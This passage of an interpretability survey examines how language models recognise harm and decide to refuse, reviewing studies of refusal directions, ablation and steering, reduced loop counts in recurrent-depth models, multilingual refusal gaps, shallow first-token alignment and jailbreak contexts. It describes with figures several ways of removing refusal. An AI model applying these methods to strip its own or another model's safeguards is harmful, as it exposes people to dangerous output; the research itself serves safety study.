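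A commenter on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* also objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao's group agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words, and said it would be interesting to find out whether models represent declining itself. A shallow effect would weaken the separate-monitor account, because a direction that promotes words like "No" and "Sorry" looks like part of choosing what to write.

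Later attempts to repeat the steering results have been mixed. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of judgements in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% at first but none in a stricter test that controlled the size of the push and included a random direction for comparison. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even very large increases in harm recognition did not make a model refuse, which conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' finding.

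The separation also depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found the harm and refusal directions in five model families, but in Llama 3.1 8B the two were closely aligned around layer 12 and diverged only in the late layers. Someone studying only that model's middle layers could reasonably conclude that it has a single direction for both. Chua and colleagues also found strong harm signals while models were writing harmful replies, even when the models had not recognised the request as harmful. But they derived these signals by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so the signals may reflect little more than the harmful words already written.

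A model's activations can contain information about harm even when the model doesn't refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier called Latent Guard that uses these activations to detect harmful requests. On persuasive requests that had got past Qwen 2's refusal, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It also kept working after models had been fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. If a developer used Latent Guard to block replies, it would be a separate monitor, but one added to the model and useful because the model hadn't acted on the information itself. Like Hilgard's hidden observer, Latent Guard reveals something that behaviour doesn't show, but unlike a hypnotised person's report, its output can't be tailored to what the experimenter seems to want.

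### Harm recognition in a model that repeats its layers

An ordinary model passes each token through its layers once. A recurrent-depth model reuses one block of layers several times and feeds the result of each pass into the next:

hₖ₊₁ = f(hₖ, x)

Here x is the text, hₖ is the activation after k passes, and f is the block of layers. After the last pass, a final layer turns the activation into probabilities for the next token. The operator chooses the number of passes when running the model. With fewer passes, the model runs faster and uses less compute, and its weights stay the same.

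Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, reduced the number of passes through the models' repeated layers and measured what the models lost. This comes closer than ablation to the gradual manipulation that Sternberg recommends. Most of their results come from the Ouro models, which were trained to run all their layers four times. Each model received the same 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests at every number of passes. A filter removed replies with too much repetition, and a safety classifier labelled the rest.

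They also trained a new probe after each pass to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a small model with extra training in reasoning:

| Passes | Harm probe score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given real help | Maths problems solved | Replies to harmful requests that passed the filter |
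|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.986 | 87.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 77.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.988 | 85.7% | 7.2% | 5.4% | 79.2% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 0.987 | 70.5% | 6.2% | 20.5% | 69.2% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 0.967 | 30.6% | 17.3% | 62.2% | 30.8% | 37.7% |

The probe was almost as accurate after one pass as after four. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was 82.7 percentage points after four passes but only 13.3 after one. The model's activations still contained the information that a request was harmful, but this had much less effect on whether the model refused.

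The one-pass figures come from small samples, because the filter left only 98 replies to harmful requests and 75 to harmless ones, and those replies may be unusual. Azizi and colleagues therefore also compared the probability of a sentence that begins to comply with that of a refusal, which requires no generated text. The complying sentence was more probable for 40.5% of harmful requests after four passes and 77% after one, while the figure for harmless requests hardly changed. The smaller Ouro model without reasoning training also shifted towards compliance on this measure, but the larger reasoning model did not.

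The two-pass results are more reliable, since nearly all the replies passed the filter. The probe performed as well as before, but harmful help rose from 3.8% to 20.5% and maths accuracy fell from 77.5% to 69.2%. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 16.8 points, about as much as harmful help rose, so most of the lost refusals appear to have become harmful answers. This is consistent with both the separate-monitor and competition accounts if real help is this model's most likely alternative to refusing. The filter catches repetition but not vague or mistaken advice, so some of the "help" may have been of little use.

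To find what the shallow model lacked, Azizi and colleagues compared its refusal direction after one pass with the direction after four. The cosine between them was only 0.486. Scoring the one-pass activations along the four-pass direction still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the score was 0.887 instead of 0.967. Some of the information that the new probe found therefore lay outside the direction linked to refusal at full depth.

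Changing that direction affected the models very differently. Ablating it at full depth cut refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 13% in Ouro-1.4B, but only from 98% to 75% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95% to 89% in the larger Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Adding it after one pass in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking raised refusals from 32% to 91% for harmful requests and from 49% to 69% for harmless ones. In the other two models, adding it raised both rates by similar amounts, so it restored refusals but not the ability to refuse the right requests.

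Reducing a model's computation can harm its other abilities more than its refusal. When Azizi and colleagues removed two of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model, it kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its maths accuracy. This result and the Ouro results do not establish a double dissociation between refusal and other abilities, because that would require both patterns in the same kind of system, and these models differ in design and training.

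Training seems to explain much of Ouro's loss of refusal at fewer passes. When Azizi and colleagues gave Ouro-1.4B ordinary safety training, which grades only the result of the final pass, the model refused 86.5% of harmless requests when run for one pass. When they instead graded the result of a randomly chosen pass, it refused 58.5%, and its refusal gap was more than three times as large. At full depth, refusal was also slightly better, and maths accuracy was the same as before the training. The original models may therefore lose refusal because they were never trained to refuse after fewer passes.

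In Ouro, the same layers that make harm readable on the first pass complete the refusal later.

### What the refusal decision depends on

An experiment by Reblitz-Richardson suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 responds mainly to a simple signal of harm. He used 42 pairs of closely matched requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's money and one about managing it honestly. He replaced part of the model's activation for one request with the corresponding part from the other request in the pair, and measured how far this moved the model towards refusal and towards a different moral judgement.

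The replaced part came from a set of directions that represent moral content. As Reblitz-Richardson widened the set from one direction to 16, its share of the full effect on moral judgement rose from 5% to 66%. Its share of the effect on refusal reached 27% with three directions and then stayed at about a quarter. The harm direction alone accounted for 33%. But the difference between refusal and judgement was not statistically significant in a direct test, which had only 42 pairs.

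Refusal and moral judgement also have nearly independent directions at the point where the model is about to reply, with a cosine of 0.10. This is limited evidence that the two are separate, because activations at that point vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, and unrelated directions can have cosines as high as 0.41 by chance. The test could have detected a link only if the cosine had been about 0.46 or more.

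Ablating the direction ended refusal in OLMo-3, while the moral judgement score fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.73. This shows that the direction matters for the refusals OLMo-3 does give, but the model refused only 25% of the requests before ablation, which makes it poorly suited to studying how a strong safeguard works.

Refusal and moral judgement are much harder to separate in Llama 3.1 8B than in OLMo-3. Replacing Llama's moral content moved refusal about as much as it moved moral judgement (85% and 79% of the full effects). Ablating the refusal direction also lowered the accuracy of Llama's moral judgements from 75% to about 60%, while ablating random directions made almost no difference.

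In GPT-OSS, refusal again seems to be linked to harm. While the model reasons, its refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and only 0.13 with the rest of its moral content. But Reblitz-Richardson did not run the replacement test on this model, so the evidence is only correlational. In Qwen 2.5, refusal depended on more than the harm cue, but the sample was too small to show whether it used moral knowledge broadly. The results from the four models follow three different patterns, and the models differ in too many ways to explain why yet.

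### Refusal before safety training

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusal direction forms mostly after pretraining, based on a comparison with the base model, which is trained only to predict text. In the base model, the direction that separates the same kinds of request has a cosine of 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction, about twice that of a matched random direction. This cosine hardly changed over the last part of pretraining, even though the base model's own direction was stabilising. By contrast, the model's moral directions were almost complete by the end of pretraining.

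Other base models refuse quite often. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to the base versions of a small Qwen model, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both kinds refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not just refusing at random.

In Qwen and Gemma, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model produced more refusals, and ablating it nearly eliminated them. Kissane and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism. The results were less clear for LLaMA 1, whose base model often replied that it did not understand a request or could not carry it out, and continued to refuse after ablation.

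These "base" models may not have learned from ordinary web text alone. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that Google had filtered Gemma's training data for safety, and that Qwen's may have included text written by earlier Qwen models. Chatbot conversations copied onto the web could also have taught both models to refuse. But such conversations can't easily explain why LLaMA 1 refused about half the requests, because its web data predates ChatGPT. One commenter suggested that a base model refuses because it predicts what an assistant would say, which is close to the role account.

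The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kissane and colleagues showed that a chat model's direction can affect some base models, while Reblitz-Richardson measured how closely two directions align in a different model. A direction with a cosine of 0.155 could still have some effect. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, a set of exploratory experiments on the same OLMo-3 family, found that harm directions from late pretraining could steer the chat model modestly, and that directions from later training stages steered it much more effectively. Refusal seems to depend partly on what a model learns in pretraining, to a degree that varies between models.

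The origin of refusal in base models doesn't settle whether refusal is a separate monitor after fine-tuning. Refusal in a base model must come from learning to predict text, which makes a dedicated safety monitor less plausible there. Fine-tuning could turn this tendency into a monitor, but it could equally build a new refusal direction that just makes certain replies more likely.

### Recognising harm in one language and refusing in another

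Some models refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a language with less training data. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* looked for the cause in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the main Indian languages. In the middle layers, the harm directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly the same, with cosines of about 0.9 or more. The model therefore seemed to recognise harm in much the same way in all six languages.

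The activations that distinguish refusing from complying changed most in the last layers, in a direction nearly at right angles to the harm direction (the cosine never exceeded 0.10). Part of this change may only reflect scale, because activations in the last layer are unusually large. The experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but hardly at all in the last layer. A request could therefore produce the same harm signal in two languages but lead to a refusal in only one of them.

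Steering showed that the harm direction can cause refusal. When the researchers added it at every token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size caused refusal about 13% of the time. Adding the harm direction at a single step had no effect on the final output. Steering with the refusal direction worked in at most one of five attempts. The refusal direction in this model could mostly reflect a decision made elsewhere, though five attempts are very few.

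The last layer's experts made refusal words more likely, while its attention made them less likely by a similar amount. Halving the attention's contribution restored refusal on 54% of the harmful requests that the model had answered, with little damage to its general ability to predict text. A second mixture-of-experts model showed a similar pattern. The competition account predicts such opposing effects, but other parts of a model could also counteract a monitor's signal before it reached the output.

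### From a readable signal to a separate monitor

A harm probe may be detecting wording or topic rather than harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the property of interest. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish ten kinds of harmful request, and their average score was 0.903 using a model's first block of layers and 0.937 using its best block. Since the first block comes so early in processing, its high score may reflect a request's topic more than any judgement about it. Azizi and colleagues matched some of their harmful and harmless requests by topic, which reduces this problem for Ouro but does not remove it.

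*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared what a probe for truth relies on in Gemma 2 9B with what affects the model's true-or-false answers. The researchers broke the model's activations into thousands of simpler components. Only about 12% of the components that mattered most to the probe were also among those that most affected the answers. Removing the shared components changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

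The gap between predicting behaviour and changing it can be wider still during training. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models using versions saved throughout training. Probes could read the answer to simple tasks almost perfectly from early on, but steering along the same directions had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. The tasks had nothing to do with harm, and Xun used a deliberately simple intervention at one layer, so a stronger one might have worked. Even so, researchers can't assume that a direction that predicts behaviour well can also be used to change it.

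The evidence on harm goes beyond probes. Steering along a harm direction changed refusal in Zhao and colleagues' models and in Sarvam-30B, so at least some models use information about harm. It is therefore reasonable to think that recognising harm and refusing are different steps, and that a model can recognise harm without refusing.

Even if a language model recognises harm separately from refusing, refusal may still be part of generation. In Nozari, Dell and Schwartz's model of picture naming, no outside process approves or blocks words. Cutting the connections between features of meaning and words would leave the features intact, but the model would name the picture wrongly. A language model could likewise recognise harm, then refuse or help through the same process that produces its other replies.

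Running Ouro with two passes comes close to changing only refusal, which would support the view that refusal is a separate monitor. But the model also loses about a tenth of its maths accuracy with two passes, and more than half with one.

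## Where and when is refusal decided?

If a separate monitor controls refusal, it should have a location in the network and act at some point before or during the reply. Researchers have looked for both. The location is hard to isolate because many parts of a model contribute to refusal, and the timing depends heavily on how developers trained the model.

### Looking for a component

Arditi and colleagues first looked for a "refusal circuit", the particular attention heads and neurons that make a model refuse. They write in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that they found a rough outline of one but learned little from it, so they studied directions instead. A direction can reflect the combined output of many components, so their later success with directions doesn't imply that any one component is responsible for refusal.

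Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, removed each of the 336 attention heads in a small Qwen model, one at a time. No single removal changed how often the model refused harmful requests, and neither did removing all the attention in a middle layer. Removing it from the first layer, or from every layer, ended refusal only because the model then wrote gibberish. Kwon did not test individual neurons, so a compact monitor could still exist there.

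Removing a group of heads can have more effect than removing one. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) studied a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off, which leaves an empty space where the reasoning would go. Removing heads that attended strongly to this space when the request was harmful lowered a probe's refusal score more than removing random heads did. This is compatible with Kwon's result, because a network can work without any one head if others do the same job. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites work by Prakash and colleagues on refusal features that stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones. With backups like these, removing one part may change nothing even if the parts together make up a monitor.

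### Several directions that affect refusal

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by adjusting a random starting direction step by step, rather than by subtracting average activations. They adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones. They also penalised any direction whose ablation changed the replies to harmless requests.

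That penalty made the directions more precise. Gemma 2 2B normally scored 55.8 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common falsehoods. Its score fell to 47.8 after ablation of the ordinary refusal direction, but only to 51.4 after ablation of the new one. Some of the harm that ablation does to other abilities therefore comes from an imprecise direction rather than a real overlap between those abilities and refusal.

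Wollschläger and colleagues found sets of up to five refusal directions at right angles to each other in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Mixing the directions in a set in any positive proportions generally gave another direction that affected refusal, although some mixtures from the larger sets worked poorly. They call the region formed by these mixtures a cone.

Directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Suppose an activation extends 3 units along r and 4 units along v, and the next layer adds half of the v value to the r value, which makes r 5. If researchers ablate v first, the next layer has nothing to add and r stays at 3. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this happen: ablating one refusal direction weakened another in later layers, even though the two were at right angles. They therefore set a stricter condition, which they call representational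 independence. Ablating v must leave the signal along r unchanged at every layer:

cos(hₗ, r) = cos(hₗ′, r)

Here hₗ is the normal activation at layer l, and hₗ′ is the activation there after ablating v. The same must hold with r and v swapped.

Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still affected refusal, though each new one was weaker than the last. Ablating more of them together made Gemma 2 2B comply with more harmful requests, and ablating four worked better than ablating the ordinary direction. Ablating several ordinary directions from different layers brought no such gain. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

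That conclusion may be too strong. The researchers acknowledge that they trained all the directions on the same target replies, which may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. Several routes into one final step, such as starting an apology, could pass the test. The search for directions can also find ones that change behaviour but that the model rarely uses. To check for this, the researchers searched for input text that lowered the signal along one of the independent directions, and the model then complied with 36% of harmful requests. But this second search also favoured text that led to an agreeable reply, so the lower signal may not have caused the compliance.

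### A shared core with category-specific parts

Models also decline requests that aren't dangerous. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares eleven kinds of refusal in three chat models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds involve safety or policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Four involve requests that are incomplete, are unanswerable, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as human, for example by asking what it ate for breakfast. The last is the mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

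Each kind of request had its own direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet steering along almost any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the wording they produced. The direction from requests that treat the model as human led to replies about not being human, and the direction from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

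Ablation separated the categories better. The researchers balanced their main test so that the unmodified model refused half of the requests it should refuse, which makes a refusal rate of 0.5 the baseline. Ablating the safety-derived direction largely ended refusals in the safety categories, but rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 remained in the four non-safety categories, where the paper describes refusals as "largely intact". When the researchers instead derived one direction from a mixture of all eleven categories, ablating it ended 87% of refusals in Qwen, 81% in Gemma and 70% in Llama on a pooled set of requests.

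On the same pooled set, ablating the safety direction ended only 2% to 14% of refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. The paper takes this as a sign that directions from single categories transfer poorly. But ablating this direction nearly eliminated several kinds of safety refusal, so it should have had a larger effect on a pool of harmful requests.

To see what the categories had in common, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of features that are easier to interpret. A small core of features appeared across the categories, and many others appeared in only one or two. Some core features seemed to represent harm in one dataset and the model's own limits in another.

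A single monitor for danger doesn't fit this pattern well, because a question with missing details isn't dangerous and shouldn't trigger it. There could be a more general monitor that decides whether to answer, or several detectors that share one way of stopping the reply. The core could also be the start of declining, which any refusal needs. This last explanation is plausible because the researchers measured the core at the last token before the reply, where a model is preparing its first words. The effect on wording also supports it, since a bare stop signal would not need to carry the content of the excuse. However, a monitor could also send the reason for refusing along with the decision to refuse.

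### The first few tokens

A refusal can form early or late in the network's layers, and early or late in the text. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* suggests that the early-middle layers determine whether to refuse and the middle layers write the result into the activations. In the multilingual Sarvam-30B, the writing seems to happen in the last layers. But the model runs through its layers again for every new token, so it has many chances to refuse.

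The model seems to recognise a problem before it commits to refusing. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) translated a medical model's internal states into words as it read requests and wrote answers. Concern about safety appeared during reading for 11 of the 14 requests the model later refused, and for none of the 20 harmless ones. It also appeared for the six harmful requests the model answered, so it didn't predict which harmful requests the model would refuse. Refusal language appeared during reading for only 5 of the 14 refused requests, but for all 14 once the answer had begun. The samples are small, and the refusal language found during the answer may reflect little more than the apology the model was writing.

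Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far into a reply safety training reaches. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and fed them, token by token, to a safety-trained model and to the base model it came from. At each position they compared the two models' predictions for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

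D = Σ p(t) ln [p(t) / q(t)]

The sum runs over every possible token t, where p is its probability in the safety-trained model and q its probability in the base model. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives 0.1 and 0.9, D is about 1.76. If the trained model gives 0.5 and 0.5 and the base model gives 0.4 and 0.6, D is 0.02.

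In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the safety-trained model's predictions for a harmful answer diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens than later on, when the two models' predictions were similar.

The opening also largely determines the rest of a base model's reply. Without a supplied opening, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful output for 69% of the requests and the Gemma base model for 85%. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first words of a refusal, those rates fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the words. Base models have already learned that text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing only the opening.

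Qi and colleagues think ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People who write example replies rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In later training, graders score the model's own replies, but a model that has learned to open with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening for them to penalise.

They tested this by giving Llama 2's chat model extra training on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the refusal came at the start as usual. In the other half, it came after between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They then supplied the start of harmful answers and counted how often the model gave harmful output:

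| Harmful tokens already in the reply | Harmful output before the extra training | Harmful output after it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, and the model's score on ordinary instructions barely fell, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Further training on harmful examples could still undo the model's safety. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in ordered stages had a similar effect, raising the suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on average across three models.

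Training can therefore change a model's tendency to refuse only at the start of a reply. On the competition account, refusal has to win before the model commits to a reply. The retrained Llama 2 seems to contradict this, since it rarely continued even after 40 harmful tokens. A defender of the account could say that the training made refusal a stronger competitor at every position, so a harmful opening no longer commits the model to continuing. But a monitor trained to keep checking throughout the reply would give the same results. Kwon found that when a reply already opens with agreement, small chat models still represent the request as harmful but mostly stop refusing, and that a base model shows the same tendency to continue.

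A model may be able to judge whether its reply is harmful while writing it, but rarely use that judgement. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the markers that normally open a model's turn into the middle of its replies. Activations at these markers separated harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the replies grew longer. Activations at the replies' own tokens gave a much weaker signal. Models seem to have learned to make this judgement at the start of a turn, so inserting the marker triggers it at any point in a reply.

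### Refusal in models that reason first

A reasoning model could decide to refuse at any point in its written thinking. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open reasoning models. Two DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-8B learned by imitating the output of larger models, a method called distillation. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, learned through trial and reward, with explicit training to reason about safety policies.

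The researchers gave four models 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each request, a model wrote five pieces of reasoning and then five replies from each piece. An automated grader scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, specific help. If one piece of reasoning always leads to a score of 0 and another always leads to 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across all the replies but zero within each piece. Fixing the reasoning substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within each piece fell to 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused.

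This is partly expected, because reasoning that ends with a decision to refuse will usually lead to a refusal. To find out where the decision formed, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and let the model finish it ten times. They did this for 32 requests each in DeepSeek's distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B. They chose requests where different reasoning had led to different outcomes, so the results don't apply to requests that a model always refuses.

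In the distilled model, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused. For one request, two openings that presented the question as coming from someone else led to average scores of 0.07 and 0.00. Two that presented it as the model's own problem led to 0.98 and 0.87, although they meant nearly the same thing. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in another model distilled from the same teacher. The role account can explain this, since the opening establishes whether the narrator is responding to a request or pursuing the topic. But a third opening in the narrator's own voice scored only 0.18, so point of view can't be the only factor.

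In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually as the model reasoned. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may copy the form of deliberation without all of its function. The two models also differ in size, so the training method may not explain the difference.

Ablating a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced their performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Ablation may be less reliable in these models partly because the written reasoning preserves the decision to refuse. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered the same distilled Llama model away from refusing. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original reasoning, 70% when they deleted it and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. When they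 stopped steering but kept the new reasoning, 48% of the effect remained.

The end of a model's reasoning may also affect whether it refuses. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a probe's refusal score dropped abruptly at the last tokens of the reasoning in models that did badly on safety tests, but dropped little or not at all in models that did well. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some models are heading toward a refusal until the end of their reasoning and then change course.

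Written reasoning is the closest thing these models have to a monitor, because it can assess the request and then determine the reply. It is a separate stage, but the model generates it with the same weights and in the same way as the rest of its output. Steering also changed both the reasoning and the reply, so these results don't meet Sternberg's test for separate processes.

### Refusal at the end of a sentence

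In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used circuit tracing to study a refusal that came partway through an answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was responding without written reasoning. Circuit tracing builds an approximate diagram of the features that led a model to produce a particular token. The prompt requested weapon instructions but disguised the weapon's name. The model decoded the name, began to answer, and refused only at the start of its next sentence.

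According to the diagram, the model had assembled the name piece by piece without connecting it to the request for instructions. Features for a dangerous request became strongly active only after the model had written a phrase that named both the weapon and the task. By then it was in the middle of a sentence, with only about a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse. The end of the sentence made a word like "However" much more likely, and the refusal followed. This effect isn't fully explained, because sentence endings seemed to work partly through attention, which the method used doesn't trace.

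Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the reverse case. With a different disguise, the same model refused a harmless question about how to detect a bomb, and its refusal wrongly implied that the user had asked how to create one. The diagram suggests that once the model had begun to refuse, it filled in creating a bomb as a plausible harmful request. When Chen and Lindsey suppressed the features for refusing, the model described the question correctly. They consider the work preliminary and couldn't identify what had triggered the refusal.

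In both cases, the text already written shaped what came next, whether the model was helping or refusing, as the competition account would predict. The first case also resembles the outer loop in Levelt's theory of speech, except that a language model has no separate comprehension system and reads and writes with the same network.

### How far the human comparison goes

The stop-signal race seems to fit Qi and colleagues' results only in part. It fits in that an apology that doesn't come early usually doesn't come at all. But in the race, the signal to stop arrives after the person has started to respond, whereas a language model has usually read the whole harmful request before it writes a word. The nearest equivalent of the signal's delay is the number of harmful tokens already in the reply. The race model predicts that more responses get through as the delay grows, until nearly all do.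 In Llama 2 before the extra training, harmful output rose from 42% to 56% as the supplied text grew from 5 tokens to 20, but reached only 57% at 40. The first few words seem to influence the choice, after which more text adds little.

Refusing is more like choosing between two buttons than like holding back from pressing one. A person who stops in time doesn't press the button, but a model that refuses has to write a reply, and that reply must be more probable than the alternatives. A model that has begun to comply can also switch to refusing at the next sentence, whereas a person who is too late has already pressed the button.

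Conflict inside production is a closer match, though only a partial one. If Haiku's mid-sentence probabilities of continuing and refusing are treated as the activations of two rival responses, the conflict between them is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, compared with 0.25 when both are equally likely. A conflict detector would therefore have registered little while the model was giving dangerous information. The refusal came when the sentence ended and grammar no longer made continuing more likely, which competition between the responses can explain without a detector. In conflict theory, the brain also measures this competition and tightens control in response, but none of these experiments tested whether a language model does that.

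## What does a model produce when its refusal signal is suppressed?

If a separate monitor controls refusal, a model capable of giving real help should mostly do so when its refusal signal is suppressed. In two experiments from mid-2026, a large share of the replies that were no longer refusals still did not give real help. Ablation studies have found more real help, so the outcome seems to depend on how researchers suppress the signal and how they score the replies.

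### Context that lowers the signal

A July 2026 preprint comparing attacks on chat models with hypnosis tests whether a lower refusal signal leads to harmful output. Its author measured the signal in one layer each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, as a cosine at the last token of the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, rewording a request barely changed the signal. It varied 19.2 times as much between harmful and harmless requests as among rewordings of the same request, compared with 0.65 times for a random direction. Adding text that discouraged refusal lowered the signal by 34% in Gemma 2 2B and by 45% in Qwen.

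The central test used 24 harmful requests that had played no part in finding the direction. The author combined each with four kinds of added context, which gave 96 pairs for each model. One kind placed the request inside a document the model had to handle, and another put many example exchanges before it. For each pair, the author recorded the refusal signal, the score of a probe trained to detect refusal, and whether the model went from refusing to complying. Both internal measures fell, and they tended to fall together. The author acknowledges that this agreement isn't independent confirmation, because both measures are computed from the same activation.

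A language model then judged whether each reply contained the harmful content. It found such content in 1% to 2.4% of replies, depending on the model tested, or about one or two out of 96. The document and the example exchanges lowered the refusal signal most, but neither produced any harmful output.

Each kind of context had only 24 pairs per model, so zero harmful replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12% at 95% confidence. Pooling the three models gives zero in 72 and lowers that limit to about 4%, but the pairs aren't fully independent because all three models answered the same requests. The drops of 34% and 45% come from the separate test with one kind of context, so they are not averages over the 96 pairs. Some of the decrease may be unrelated to suppression, because a neutral rewording also lowered the probe's score, though by less.

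The contexts that defeat refusal also vary between models that differ only by chance. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. They tested the models on 91 templates, each a fixed text that can be wrapped around different harmful requests. The same template was most effective against both models in only 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs on the same data, compared with 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their later training examples. Contexts that produced nothing harmful in Gemma and Qwen might therefore produce harmful output in other models, or even in the same models retrained from scratch.

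### Two ways of losing a third of the signal

The July preprint's author also removed part of the refusal direction directly, with a partial ablation:

h′ = h − α (h · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and α sets how much of it is removed, from 0 (no change) to 1 (full ablation). In Gemma 2 2B, full ablation raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 90%. Compliance rose along a smooth S-shaped curve, reaching half its maximum, about 45%, at α = 0.33. Removing about a third of the direction therefore roughly halved refusal, but the same model produced almost no harmful output when context lowered the signal by 34%.

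The two doses are probably not equivalent, so this is not good evidence that the signal has little to do with what the model writes under added context. The ablation was applied to every token, at the embeddings and at every layer's output. Each layer's output includes whatever the earlier layers added, so a partial ablation probably compounds. If nothing replaced what was lost, a component along r̂ would shrink to 0.67 of its size after one layer, 0.45 after two, 0.30 after three and 0.09 after six. A nominal dose of a third could therefore remove most of the signal well before the middle of the network. The 34% drop from context was measured at one layer and one token, and the model could still use the direction everywhere else. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* reports that full ablation prevents the model from representing the direction at all. Adding context does nothing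 comparable.

The cosine between an activation and the refusal direction can also fall while the activation's component along that direction stays the same. For example, if the refusal direction is (3, 4), an activation of (4, 3) has a component of 4.8 along it and a cosine of 0.96 with it. If added text contributes (4, −3), which is at right angles to the refusal direction, the activation becomes (8, 0). Its component is still 4.8, but its cosine drops by 37.5% to 0.60. Ablation would reduce the component itself. Adding a perpendicular vector could still weaken refusal, because models rescale activations before each layer uses them, but this differs from removing a third of the component.

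The effect of changing the signal also depends on the layer and token. Chang and colleagues took two models from separate pretraining runs on the same data and gave the first model the second's refusal signal on each request. Two models from the same run agree much more closely on which requests to refuse, so they measured how much of this gap in agreement the edit closed. Changing the signal at layer 13, from the last token of the prompt onwards, closed 48% of the gap. The same kind of edit at layer 11 and the second-to-last token closed 3% on average, and in some pairs it made the models agree less. A large change in the signal at layer 11 can therefore have almost no effect on refusal.

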